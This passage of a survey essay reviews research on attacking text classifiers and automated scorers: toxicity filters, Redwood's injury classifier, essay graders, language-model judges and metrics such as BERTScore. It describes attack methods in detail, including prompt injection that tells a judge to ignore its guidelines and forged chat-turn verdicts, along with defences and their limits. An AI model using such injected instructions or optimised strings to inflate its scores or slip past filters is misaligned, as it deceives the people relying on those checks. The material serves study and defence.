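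An altered spelling that evaded the filter in one sentence was likely to evade it in others. Hosseini and colleagues note that an attacker could therefore compile a dictionary of such spellings instead of searching for new ones for each comment.

*All You Need is "Love"* (2018) deleted the spaces between words and added the word "love", which brought the scores of all the 2017 example sentences it tested below 0.40. A word-based model treats a sentence without spaces as one unknown word, so "love" may be the only word it recognises.

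*Fall of Giants* (2021) found that invisible characters had a weaker effect, lowering Perspective's median score for hateful sentences from 0.95 to about 0.84. At that score, a typical hateful sentence would evade a filter with a threshold of 0.9 but not one with a threshold of 0.5.

Sometimes the attack produced no score. *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) describes sentences with so many letters replaced by numbers that Perspective returned an error message saying it needed more training data for the language. The attack then succeeds only if the site publishes comments that have no score.

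### Repairs

Hosseini and colleagues suggested three defences. The first, adversarial training, would need examples of every variant of every insult, which they considered impractical. The second, a spelling checker, could undo many disguises, but they noted that it might cause more false alarms. The third was to block users temporarily after several failed attempts. This would slow down someone experimenting on the site, but an attacker could find a spelling that works on Perspective's public website and then post it in a single attempt.

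Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano tried repairing the text before Perspective scored it. They took 24 toxic comments and generated 1,000 disguised versions of each at two levels of distortion, using lookalike characters, stray punctuation and repeated letters. Perspective's average score fell below 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments at the milder level and for 22 at the stronger level.

Their filter looks for approximate matches to a list of toxic terms and restores the normal spelling. At the milder level, this brought the average score back to within 0.03 of the original for all but three comments. At the stronger level there were four exceptions, and the worst remained 0.26 below the original. Processing took about twice as long.

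The test was easier than real use, however, because the list of toxic terms came from the same 24 comments. A deployed filter would have to handle new insults.

The same filter handles negation by deleting the negated insult. "If they voted for Hilary they are NOT idiots" scored 86%, which fell to 25% when "NOT idiots" was removed and 24% when it was replaced with "clever". Most of the 24 negated comments fell below 50% after the deletions, although some contained other toxic words missing from the list.

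*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a new version of Jigsaw's model that reads a comment as raw bytes instead of looking up words or word fragments in a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the model scores blocks of one to four bytes and blends them according to those scores, so it learns which groups of characters belong together. Since "idiiot" shares most of its bytes with "idiot", the misspelling should affect the toxicity score less.

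The new model matched or outperformed strong alternatives in tests that included obfuscated text, though Lees and colleagues say work on such attacks is ongoing. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) tested the updated Perspective on a new benchmark and still found serious shortcomings in several categories of toxic language.

Negation has remained a problem. *Not-in-Perspective* (Alexiou and Mertoguno, 2026) proposes a fix that treats "not" as a logical operation. If an insult has toxicity TS, its negation should have toxicity 1 − TS. The program uses a grammatical tagger to split a comment into negated and ordinary segments, and Perspective scores each one separately. If a negated segment scores above 0.5, the program subtracts its score from 1. It then averages the segments' scores, weighted by word count.

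One of the 2017 sentences, with its insult negated, splits into four segments:

| Segment | Words | Perspective's score | Score used |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Climate change is happening and it is" | 7 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| "not changing" | 2 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| "in our favor. If you think differently you are" | 9 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| "not an idiot" | 3 | 0.932 | 0.068 |

The weighted average is (7 × 0.068 + 2 × 0.034 + 9 × 0.12 + 3 × 0.068) / 21, or about 0.09. Alexiou and Mertoguno report 0.107, possibly because they used a different word count. Perspective gave the whole sentence 0.8. The 0.5 rule keeps phrases such as "not changing" from getting a toxicity of 0.966.

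Another version gets separate scores from Perspective for the comment without "not", for the insult and for the rest of the comment. It uses these scores to estimate the weights, or how strongly the insult and the rest each count towards the total. A third approach replaces negated words with their antonyms, but many insults have no antonym.

Alexiou and Mertoguno tested the repairs on two sets of comments, one of 382 and one of 418, after adding "not" before the most toxic words. Perspective alone scored only 0.3% of the comments below 0.5. Weighting by word count raised this to 82% on the smaller set and 87% on the larger, and the estimated weights raised it to 84% and 86%. The antonym methods raised it to between 37% and 42%.

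I would not read much into these percentages. Every comment in the test was negated and counted as harmless, so a filter that approved everything would have scored 100%. Some of the comments also contained other highly toxic words, which makes the "harmless" label doubtful. The test doesn't measure how often the repair lets real abuse through. The word-count average makes this a concern, because an insult in a short segment loses weight when the rest of the comment is long and polite.

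### Repeating the experiments

Perspective's scores have changed over time, often without notice. In one study, Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano found that the scores of their insulting comments rose between February and September 2017, while those of the negated versions tended to fall but mostly stayed above 0.5.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on a much larger scale. In February 2023 they rescored a standard collection of about 100,000 prompts that Perspective had first scored before September 2020. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored the outputs of language models in a public benchmark, and one model moved from 35th to 23rd place in the toxicity ranking although its outputs were the same.

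The original and altered text need scores from the same version of the model. Otherwise, retraining can look like a successful attack or hide one. For example, the 2017 sentence about climate change, with its insult intact, scored 84% when Hosseini and colleagues tested it and 95% in Alexiou and Mertoguno's experiment. Alexiou and Mertoguno do not date the 95% score, but their paper cites web pages last opened in April 2022, so the score may be years older than the paper.

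Researchers will be unable to check earlier results on Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, after December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives that date as the last day of service and cites lower demand for a standalone tool. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, survey 241 papers that use or study Perspective and conclude that the closure makes benchmarks based on it irreproducible. Jigsaw retrained the model without letting users choose a fixed version, so researchers could not return to the model behind an earlier result even while the service was running.

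They also criticise how researchers used the scores. Jigsaw normalised them on a balanced set of toxic and non-toxic comments, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten such comments on a real site are toxic. Researchers nevertheless turned scores into labels at thresholds such as 0.7, often without reporting which threshold they used.

Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. The archive will preserve a reference point for existing texts, but it is of little use for repeating an attack, because an attack creates new texts and needs a score for each. Researchers would need the model itself to do that, and Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its versions of the model. They recommend that new projects use models with downloadable weights and clear version numbers.

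### Redwood's injury filter

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted to see how close a filter could come to never failing. They were interested in future AI systems for which a single failure could be catastrophic, and used a harmless task as a stand-in. A language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth. A classifier then estimates the probability that the fourth sentence introduces an injury, defined as anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and the filter rejects the sentence if that probability is too high.

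Attackers could write anything in both the opening and the continuation. They had no original text to stay close to, so an attack succeeded if the classifier gave the continuation a low score and people judged that it contained an injury.

The baseline classifier had 304 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and learned from 166,210 labelled examples. Redwood then carried out three rounds of adversarial training, each with a different kind of attack:

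1. Contractors wrote injurious passages by hand while watching the score. This added 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrased those passages, and Redwood kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. This added 12,514.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with the help of a special tool, which added 4,904.

After each round, Redwood trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. For the final comparison, it removed an equal number of ordinary examples each time, so all four classifiers had the same amount of training data.

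The tool used the classifier's gradients to highlight the words most likely to affect the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, a second language model proposed plausible replacements, and the tool ranked them by how much each would lower the score. This resembles TextFooler, except that a person decides which substitutions to accept and whether the text still describes an injury.

Redwood published the log of one attack. It begins with a character who expects to search through a hundred bodies.

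| Time | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3:27 | Starting text | 0.67 |
| 3:35 | Suggested words near the beginning | 0.27 |
| 3:42 | Many more suggested words | 0.066 |
| 3:42 | A new clause, written by hand | 0.11 |
| 3:46 | Suggested words near the end | 0.0059 |
| 3:46 | A new ending, written by hand | 0.072 |
| 3:48 | More suggested words | 0.0034 |
| 3:50 | Final edits, by hand and with the tool | 0.002 |

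Twice, the score rose after the attacker added something by hand, and the tool's suggestions brought it back down. The prose got worse in the process, and by the end it included "a hundred mummified rotting bodies in that maze alone".

### A stricter threshold

While collecting training examples, Redwood accepted an attack if the score fell below 0.05, but it set the finished filters' thresholds between 0.0017 and 0.0021. A passage that scored 0.03 was therefore good enough for the training set but would not have passed a finished filter. On the logit scale, lowering a score from 0.67 to 0.05 covers only about half the distance to 0.0018, the final classifier's threshold.

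Redwood set these thresholds by the quality of the stories. Contractors compared pairs of continuations, and from their choices the researchers estimated how often people would prefer a filtered continuation to an unfiltered one, with ties counting as half. They then took the lowest threshold at which this figure was still reliably above 48%, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. (Developers of detectors of AI-written text usually start from the false positive rate instead.)

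At these thresholds the classifiers rejected between 24.5% and 27.8% of harmless continuations. This did little damage because the language model could generate another continuation, up to 100 times. A toxicity filter for a comment section can't replace the comments it rejects, and users would presumably leave if it hid a quarter of the harmless ones. Its operator therefore has much less room to defend it with such strict thresholds.

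On ordinary text, the strict threshold seems to account for nearly all of the filter's reliability. In a test on 100,033 new passages, 2,447 of which contained injuries, the baseline and the final classifier each missed two. Redwood estimated that, of every 100,000 filtered continuations, about 3 would still contain an injury with the baseline and 2.2 with the final classifier, a difference well within the margin of error.

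Standard training is poorly suited to a threshold as low as 2%. It rewards a classifier as much for raising an injurious passage's score from 50% to 100% as for raising it from 1% to 2%, because both double the probability, but only the second change affects whether the filter rejects the passage. Ziegler and colleagues tried several training objectives designed to account for this, but the resulting classifiers behaved much the same.

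### Minutes per failure

Adversarial training made more difference when people were trying to defeat the filter. Redwood measured this by the average working time a contractor needed to find a failure:

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. In the main evaluation with the tool, contractors had to beat the strict thresholds, but the screen rescaled them so that the target still appeared as 0.05. The contractors did not know which classifier they were attacking, and other people checked that each passage contained an injury.

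Training roughly doubled the time in both columns. But attackers with the tool needed only slightly longer to defeat the final classifier than attackers without it needed to defeat the baseline, so the better attack software cancelled out most of the gain from the three rounds of training. Both tests also used kinds of attack that the final classifier had trained on, so they are weak evidence of how well it would resist a new kind.

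Working time has an advantage over the number of queries or the share of words changed, because it includes the effort of thinking up an attack and keeping its meaning intact. But it depends heavily on who is attacking and what they are looking for. Redwood's contractors mostly found borderline cases, in which the injury was indirect or had happened earlier. After about an hour with the same tool, a researcher looking for something more blatant got a sentence beginning "His heart exploded, and he died instantly" past the filter.

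## Essay graders and language-model judges

A student who attacks an essay grader benefits from any increase in the score, even if it doesn't cross a threshold. But the student rarely sees the grader's output before the exam is over, so they have little chance to search for edits that suit a particular essay. The most useful attack is therefore one prepared in advance that works on any essay.

Automated graders are either trained graders or language-model judges. Trained graders learn from essays that people have already marked, often with a separate model for each exam question. Language-model judges are general-purpose models that receive marking instructions and a text in the same prompt and reply with a mark. Researchers use these judges mainly to rate the output of other language models, and most known attacks on the judges come from that work.

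### Ruined essays that keep their marks

A grader is overstable if its mark hardly changes when someone ruins the essay, and oversensitive if its mark jumps when someone adds a few words. Perspective made both errors in 2017. Its score hardly changed when someone negated an insult, but changed a lot when someone disguised one.

*Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) tested three trained grading models on a public collection of about 13,000 answers by high-school students to eight exam questions. One model used BERT, another (SkipFlow) was designed to follow how ideas connect across an essay, and the third, a memory network, compared each essay with stored example essays for every mark. Their agreement with human markers ranged from 0.74 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

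To find out which words a mark depended on, the researchers used a method called integrated gradients. It starts from an empty input b, moves gradually towards the essay x, and adds up how strongly the mark F responds to each part i of the essay along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂x_i dα

If an empty essay gets zero, these values add up to the essay's mark, so each one is a word's contribution to it.

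Singla and colleagues then deleted the words that contributed least. When they removed a quarter of the words, the BERT grader kept at least 95% of its original agreement with human markers, and the other two graders did so with even more words removed. Removing 40% of the words changed the memory network's marks by less than 1%, although the remaining text was no longer grammatical.

The three graders gave one essay 25, 16 and 4 out of 30. When the essay was cut, for each grader, to the 40% of words that most affected that grader's score, and those words were put in random order, the scores were 26, 15 and 5. In another example, adding a false statement to the start of an essay raised two of the scores by one point and left the third unchanged.

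Two experienced examiners compared samples of the altered essays with the originals. They agreed that the altered essays should lose marks in every overstability test except the one that replaced words with near-synonyms. In that test, they recommended a lower mark in 78% of cases.

In the study's three graders, rare words tended to lower the mark and common words to raise it. This does not support the common complaint that automated graders reward obscure vocabulary, which critics have shown with BABEL, a program that writes grammatical nonsense full of rare words.

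### Three words that move the mark

Singla and colleagues tested for oversensitivity by building universal triggers, short strings that shift the mark on almost any essay. The search starts with one common word repeated several times and uses the grader's gradients to choose words that shift the mark more. It therefore requires access to the grader's parameters, but any student can copy a trigger once someone has found it.

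The paper reports that as few as three added tokens (words or pieces of words) changed the marks of about 99% of essays, though its abstract gives 95%. The detailed results vary much more, depending on the question and on whether the tokens were meant to raise or lower marks. Three tokens meant to raise marks did so for 41% to 100% of essays, and three meant to lower marks did so for 14% to 81%. With 20 tokens, the ranges were 61% to 100% for raising marks and 20% to 99% for lowering them.

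These percentages count any change in the mark, however small, but some of the changes were large. On a question marked from 0 to 4, a string of three abstract nouns raised every mark SkipFlow gave, by half the scale on average. About 80% of the attacks also worked on questions other than the one used to find the trigger, which matters to a student who doesn't know the question in advance.

A grader's score can stay almost the same when 40% of an essay is removed, yet change sharply when three words are added. Singla and colleagues explain both errors by the way the graders add up the effects of individual words and largely disregard their order and context. Because most words have little effect, deleting or scrambling them barely changes the score, but adding the few that have a large effect does change it.

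The trigger words contributed about three times as much to the mark as words in a normal essay. Many were rare, archaic or foreign, and some had appeared in the training essays alongside only a few of the possible marks. Certain misspellings, for instance, were associated with a mark of zero. The graders had learned these coincidences as signs of quality. The human examiners thought a trigger should slightly lower an essay's mark, so raising the mark is an error in direction as well as size.

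### Detecting altered essays

Earlier studies had found that adversarial training did little to protect essay graders. Singla and colleagues instead built two detectors that could pass suspicious essays to a human marker.

The trigger detector is a small neural network that looks for unusual patterns in the contributions of every word. It was right 94.3% of the time on average, even though the test triggers were new to it. But half of the test essays contained triggers, and the share in a real exam would presumably be far smaller. On one question, the detector caught 99% of the essays with triggers at a precision of 84%, which implies that it also flagged about 19% of the essays without them. If one essay in a hundred contained a trigger, about 95% of the flagged essays would be trigger-free, and people would have to reread about a fifth of all essays.

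The detector for ruined essays measures perplexity, or how unlikely a text is under a language model. It learns the usual range from normal essays and flags any essay outside that range. On three representative questions, it flagged at least 98% of the shuffled essays, all of the BABEL nonsense essays and 80% to 83% of the essays with replaced words. It accepted about 99% of normal essays.

In a pilot study with a large language-testing company, 3 experts and 20 test-takers tried to fool the company's grader. Detectors caught 92% of the attempts that used triggers, repetition, invented words or nonsense, but only 52% of those that used bad grammar or repeated part of the question. These last two tactics are hard to treat as cheating, because weak writers make honest mistakes and good answers often begin by restating the question.

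### How a language model gives a mark

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, distinguishes three ways of using a language model as a judge. A pointwise judge gives a single text an absolute score, a pairwise judge picks the better of two texts, and a listwise judge ranks a longer list.

The simplest way to get a pointwise mark is to take the number that the model writes. If the model's probabilities are available, the user can instead average all the possible marks from 1 to K, weighting each by its probability:

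mark = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + K × P(K)

Suppose an attacker adds two words, one at a time, to an answer that a judge marks out of 5. The probabilities might change as follows:

| Version | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Written mark | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 3 | 3.10 |
| One word added | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 3 | 3.31 |
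| Two words added | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 4 | 3.59 |

An attacker who sees only the written mark has no reason to keep the first word, because the mark stays at 3. The average rises by 0.21, so an attacker who sees it can tell that the word helped. Attackers of sentiment classifiers gain the same advantage when they see probabilities instead of labels.

### A phrase for any text

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, used the weighted average to search for phrases that raise the mark of any text when added to its end. They assumed that an attacker could not experiment on the real judge, so they searched on FlanT5-xl, a small 3-billion-parameter model, and then tried the phrases on other judges.

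Their search is greedy, meaning that it fixes one word at a time and never goes back. It adds each word from an English word list to a set of training texts and keeps the word that gives the highest average mark. It then repeats the process for the next position. If δ₁…δ_l are the words chosen so far, the next one is

δ_(l+1) = argmax over δ of the average mark of (text + δ₁…δ_l + δ)

The training set contained only 40 machine-written news summaries or 24 chatbot replies. For absolute marks, the search produced mostly strings of extravagant praise, including adverbs so rare that few readers would know them. The effects of the four-word phrases on marks for overall quality were:

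| Judge | Summaries, before → after | Chat replies, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-xl (used for the search) | 3.73 → 4.74 | 2.93 → 4.63 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 3.74 → 4.44 | 2.32 → 3.09 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 1.92 → 1.83 | 1.57 → 1.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.76 → 3.52 | 2.57 → 2.36 |

The phrases worked on Llama 2 but had little effect, or even the opposite effect, on the other two judges. Shorter phrases sometimes transferred better. The first three words of the phrase for chat replies raised GPT-3.5's average mark from 2.57 to 3.61, but adding the fourth lowered it to 2.36. Raina and colleagues suggest that longer phrases may fit the small model's peculiarities too closely.

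Marks for a narrower quality were easier to inflate. When the judges marked how well a reply continued the conversation, Mistral's average rose from 2.01 to 3.27. The paper also reports that a single word raised GPT-3.5's marks from 3.02 to 4.85, but this is doubtful because the whole table of results for GPT-3.5 is identical to the one for FlanT5-xl. According to the abstract, the phrases can get maximum marks from unseen models whatever the text, but most of these results don't support such a strong claim.

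### Why comparisons are harder to manipulate

Raina and colleagues ran the same search against pairwise judging. A pairwise judge may favour whichever text comes first, so they asked for each comparison in both orders and averaged the answers. If F(i, j) is the probability that the judge prefers text i when it appears before text j, then

P(i beats j) = ½ [F(i, j) + 1 − F(j, i)]

When a judge compares texts with each other, a text's score is its average probability of beating the others. The best four-word adversarial phrase for the overall quality of summaries raised this average only from 50% to 51.3%, even on the model used to find the phrase. An attacked summary's average rank improved from 8.5 out of 16 to 8.0, whereas attacked summaries reached an average rank of 1.03 when the judge gave absolute marks. The attack on comparisons worked somewhat better for factual consistency, raising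 the average probability to 57.1%.

One likely reason is that a pairwise judge always compares the altered text with an unaltered one. To raise an absolute score, an added phrase only has to make the model more likely to output "5". In a comparison, the phrase has to make the text look better than every rival, none of which the attacker has seen.

Using two orders might also make the attack harder, because the same phrase must push the judge towards answering "A" when the attacked text comes first and "B" when it comes second. Raina and colleagues tested this by searching for phrases with the attacked text always in the same position. The best average rank was 6.2, compared with 7.0 for the best phrase in the two-order test, so the conflict between orders explains little of the difference.

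The size of the gap also reflects how tightly absolute marks cluster. Before the attack, the averages for the 16 sets of summaries all lay between 3.61 and 3.79, so a gain of a few tenths of a mark can move a text above most of the others.

However, ranking 16 texts in this way takes 240 requests to the judge, whereas marking them takes 16. The comparisons also produce an order instead of marks, so an examiner would still need some essays with known marks to turn the order into grades.

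### Inserted instructions and optimised strings

The phrases of praise are optimised strings, which a search selects for their effect on the score, whether or not they make sense. An inserted instruction, also called prompt injection, is a message to the judge in ordinary language. The attacker might tell the judge to ignore its guidelines, claim that the marking is finished, or invent reasons for a high mark. This can work because the judge receives its real instructions and the student's answer in one text. A trained essay grader doesn't follow instructions, so an inserted message raises the mark only if its words happen to affect the score.

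Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, compared 15 attacks of both kinds. They generated deliberately poor answers, checked by hand that the answers were poor, and asked judges either to mark each one out of 10 or to compare it with a good reference answer. On translations, an attack that combined several types of inserted instruction was the most effective against all four judges on every measure. It succeeded in 94.6% of cases when judges gave marks and 51.1% when they compared answers.

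Strings optimised with another model's gradients transferred poorly to the judges. Searches that rewrote the whole answer using the judge's scores did better, but not as well as the combined instructions. Every search had a fixed budget, so an attacker with a larger one might do better. But inserted instructions have an advantage that extra computing cannot easily supply, because they rely on the ability to follow instructions, which all these judges share.

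The two success rates for the combined attack are not directly comparable. In a comparison, the poor answer must beat a good one, and a judge that chose at random would let it win half the time. With absolute marks, an attack counts as successful if this quantity is above zero:

0.1 × (new mark − old mark) − (new quality − old quality)

The quality scores come from a separate automatic measure between 0 and 1. Subtracting the change in quality is sensible in principle, but any positive result counts as a success, however small, even if the mark doesn't rise. If an inserted instruction lowers the measured quality from 0.50 to 0.45 and the judge still gives 4 out of 10, the result is 0.05, which counts as a success. The 94.6% therefore includes any cases of overstability like this one, as well as inflated marks.

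The average size of the effect is more informative than the success rate. Across seven attacks, the success rate against GPT-5 was 82.8%, but the average adjusted change was 0.118, or about 1.2 marks out of 10. Some combinations of attack and model produced much larger changes. An instruction to ignore the earlier context shifted the adjusted mark of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight reasoning model, by 0.86, most of the scale. Li, Xu and colleagues found no consistent advantage for reasoning models or for models trained specifically to judge.

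The attacks' success also depended on the task. In comparisons, they succeeded on average in 69.6% of cases with news summaries but only about 30% with logic, mathematics and factual questions. Marking essays is probably more like judging summaries, because both require weighing style, relevance and completeness rather than just checking an answer.

### Forged verdicts

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) presents an attack that searches for short strings a language model might plausibly write itself. The attack takes the model's most likely continuations of a prompt, up to seven tokens long, and tests which ones change a judge's verdict on a wrong answer from "No" to "Yes". Most of the experiments use yes-or-no judges, but a smaller one tested a model that gives marks from 1 to 5.

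In one experiment, researchers found adversarial strings using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, then inserted them into 100 poor answers marked by a model with 70 billion. The mean mark rose from 2.68 to 4.16, and the share of answers marked 4 or higher rose from 37.7% to 80.9%. Many of the strongest strings imitated the hidden markers that open a chatbot's turn and then gave a favourable verdict, as if the judge had already answered.

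The 4.16 average probably overstates the effect of a typical string. Under one definition in the paper, it averages the results of the best string of each length. Another definition counts only marks of at least 4, but it can't be right for the whole table, since two of the averages are below 4. For some lengths, the table also lists more successful strings than strings tested. The experiment is good evidence that such strings can transfer from a small yes-or-no judge to a much larger scorer, but weaker evidence of how often they do.

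In the main experiments, success depended heavily on where the string was placed. When it replaced the entire answer, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of the wrong answers in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, counting a success if any string in the pool fooled the judge. These pools were large. On one mathematics dataset, a pool of 936 strings fooled a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge on 99.9% of answers, but the string that had worked on the most prompts during the search fooled it on only 32.7%.

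A student would normally add a string to an existing answer instead. In that test, the pools fooled one judge on 58.1% of wrong answers, another on 27.5%, and the other six on 0% to 23%.

### A commercial judging service

Li, Xu and colleagues also attacked PAI-Judge, an Alibaba Cloud service that returns marks out of 10 for accuracy, fluency and three other qualities, and an overall mark. Five types of inserted instruction barely changed the marks for the one answer they examined. The researchers did not report trying the combined attack, which was the strongest in their other tests.

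They then had a language model repeatedly rewrite a flawed answer, using the service's marks as a guide and keeping the answer's errors. This did not reliably raise the marks either. Finally, they appended varying amounts of repetitive, irrelevant text to the rewritten answer. The standard version's overall mark moved between about 4 and 8, reaching 8 at a total length of 2,000 characters. The "Plus" version was more erratic, with an overall mark of about 1 at two intermediate lengths and 8 at 2,000 characters.

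The experiment used a single answer, so it cannot show how common the problem is. An attacker would also need to see the marks to find a length that helps, since some lengths made the mark much worse.

### Defending a judge

Several defences leave the judge itself unchanged. Li, Xu and colleagues tested eight of them on translations, where attacks on an undefended judge succeeded about 60% of the time. Six of the results were:

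| Defence | Attacks that still succeed | Normal behaviour preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Break words into unusual pieces | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Reject texts with high perplexity | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| Ask a language model to spot attacks | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Separate instructions and answer by a fixed format | 59.8% | 84.1% |
| Put marks around the answer | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Add a warning to the judge's prompt | 61.8% | 93.0% |

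The last column gives the share of honest answers accepted by the two methods that reject texts, and for the other methods it measures how little the marks of unaltered answers change. The defences that stopped the most attacks also did the most damage, and simple changes to the prompt had almost no effect. Asking a language model to look for attacks offered the best balance, but the model still rejected a third of honest answers.

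Perplexity was also a poor detector of the phrases found by Raina and colleagues, although they call it fairly effective. Its F1 score, which combines precision and the share of attacks caught, was between about 0.7 and 0.82. Half of their test texts contained an attack, so a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67. Against one two-word phrase, the detector caught 98.8% of attacks with a precision of 53.9%, which implies it also flagged about 84% of the unaltered texts.

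The wording of a judge's prompt can greatly affect how often attacks succeed. An attack that made the marking appear complete succeeded against a Mistral judge in 37.5% of comparisons when the judge was given a plain prompt and in 96.3% when it was given a more elaborate one. Li, Xu and colleagues then changed one part of the elaborate prompt at a time and kept the versions that resisted best, which reduced the rate to 14.2%. But the final prompt made OpenChat, the model they had used for the tuning, more vulnerable, raising the average success rate of three attacks from 2.1% with the original elaborate prompt to 6.1%.

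Removing chat markers from answers protects some judges from forged verdicts much better than others. Li, Wu and Liu discarded every attack string that contained a special marker, a role name or a word such as "answer" or "yes". The remaining strings fooled Omni-Judge, a judge of mathematics answers, on 1.4% of wrong answers, down from 30.4%. With Qwen3-30B, the rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary phrases worked nearly as well when they replaced the whole answer.

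Retraining the judge can help if the examples are varied enough. When Li, Wu and Liu trained Omni-Judge on strings sampled without regard to type, it learned to reject strings from the same family of models, but strings from other families still fooled it on 32.3% of wrong answers, slightly more than before retraining. Giving equal weight to nine types of string from the same pool lowered the rate to 10.0%. The rate was 12.3% against 3,954 strings from a later search.

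Schools can also keep a human marker. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 1,545 trial exam essays from Estonia, each marked by two people. The models received the official marking criteria and the essay in one prompt, which leaves room for inserted instructions, and could give up to 27 points. The researchers found that automated marking could match human performance, but they recommend that people remain responsible for the final mark.

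In Estonia's upper secondary exam, two people mark each essay and the student receives the average. A third person reads the essay if the marks differ by more than 30%, which happened with 8.5% of essays in 2024. If a language model replaced one of the first two markers, an attack that added 6 points to its mark would add 3 to the average. If the 30% is measured against the maximum mark of 27, a 6-point gap would be too small to bring in the third marker. The human marker would probably notice an instruction addressed to a machine, but might mistake a few strange adverbs for clumsy writing.

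## Metrics that score translations and summaries

Developers of translation and summarisation systems can't ask people to grade every output of every version, so they rely on metrics, which score a system's output (the candidate) by comparing it with a reference, usually a translation or summary written by a person. In *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, Mu and Lim cite a survey in which more than 90% of studies of neural text generation used automatic scores as their main evidence.

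The usual danger with metrics is that developers who tune a system to raise its score will unintentionally exploit the metric's faults. Few people attack metrics maliciously. A metric can give bad text a high score or penalize slight damage far too heavily.

### Comparing a candidate with a reference

The older metrics count shared words. ROUGE-1, which is common in summarisation, is

ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words / (words in candidate + words in reference)

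ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. BLEU is a similar measure for translation. The reference "the movie was excellent" and the candidate "the film was great" share two of their four words, so ROUGE-1 is 0.5 even though they mean almost the same thing.

BERTScore uses a language model to turn each token of the candidate and reference texts into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. For each token in the candidate, it takes the highest cosine similarity to any token in the reference, and the average of these values is the precision P. The same calculation starting from the reference gives the recall R, and the final score is 2PR / (P + R). Matching "film" to "movie" therefore adds most of what an exact match would add to the score.

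BLEURT and COMET learn from human ratings. People rate machine translations, most often from 0 to 100, and COMET learns to predict the rating from the source text, the candidate translation and the reference (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*). BLEURT works similarly but doesn't use the source, and some versions of COMET don't use the reference.

### A full stop that outscores the summarisers

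Mu and Lim count an attack as successful if text that is obviously worse than a real summary scores higher than the best of six well-known summarisers. This rule needs no human raters, provided the text is bad enough.

With BERTScore's default settings, a single full stop scored higher on average than the best of six summarisers, SimCLS. The full stop averaged about 0.892 against natural sentences, while SimCLS averaged 0.8885 on a standard collection of news articles. The two averages come from different reference texts, but the full stop also scored higher in the paper's one printed news example, with 0.885 against 0.856 for a good machine summary. The margin looks small because BERTScore's results fall within a narrow range. All six summarisers, published over about five years, scored between 0.864 and 0.889.

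A full stop scores zero on ROUGE, so Mu and Lim also built a text that scores well on both metrics. For ROUGE, they trained a model to predict which words of an article would appear in the reference summary, then copied the longest runs of those words from the article. The result is full of fragments such as "Pietersen scored 170 for Surrey in The."

To attack BERTScore, Mu and Lim used a genetic search like the one in the hard-label attack on film reviews. The search started with ten random strings of symbols, without letters or digits, and combined and mutated those with the highest BERTScore against one reference summary. It stopped when a string reached a BERTScore of 0.88 or after 2,000 generations. Mu and Lim then found the summary on which the best string scored lowest and repeated the search on that summary, starting from that string. After about five rounds, the string scored well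 against almost any summary.

BERT processes at most 512 tokens. Mu and Lim made the string of symbols longer than that and put it first, so the fragments after it had no effect on BERTScore. ROUGE ignores the symbols and counts only the fragments.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLS | 46.67 | 22.15 | 43.54 | 88.85 |
| BART, another summariser | 44.16 | 21.28 | 40.90 | 88.62 |
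| Attack, runs of at least three words | 46.71 | 20.39 | 43.56 | 87.80 |
| Attack, runs of at least two words | 48.18 | 19.84 | 45.35 | 87.80 |

The combined text is gibberish, but by Mu and Lim's rule it succeeds on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. It does not succeed on ROUGE-2 or BERTScore, where it beats only the three weakest summarisers.

A check for long runs of symbols would stop this attack. Mu and Lim also suggest comparing grammatical structure, but this looks less useful because their text scored 0.168 on that measure, almost the same as BART's 0.170 and higher than two of the other summarisers.

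### A translator that wrote hotel reviews

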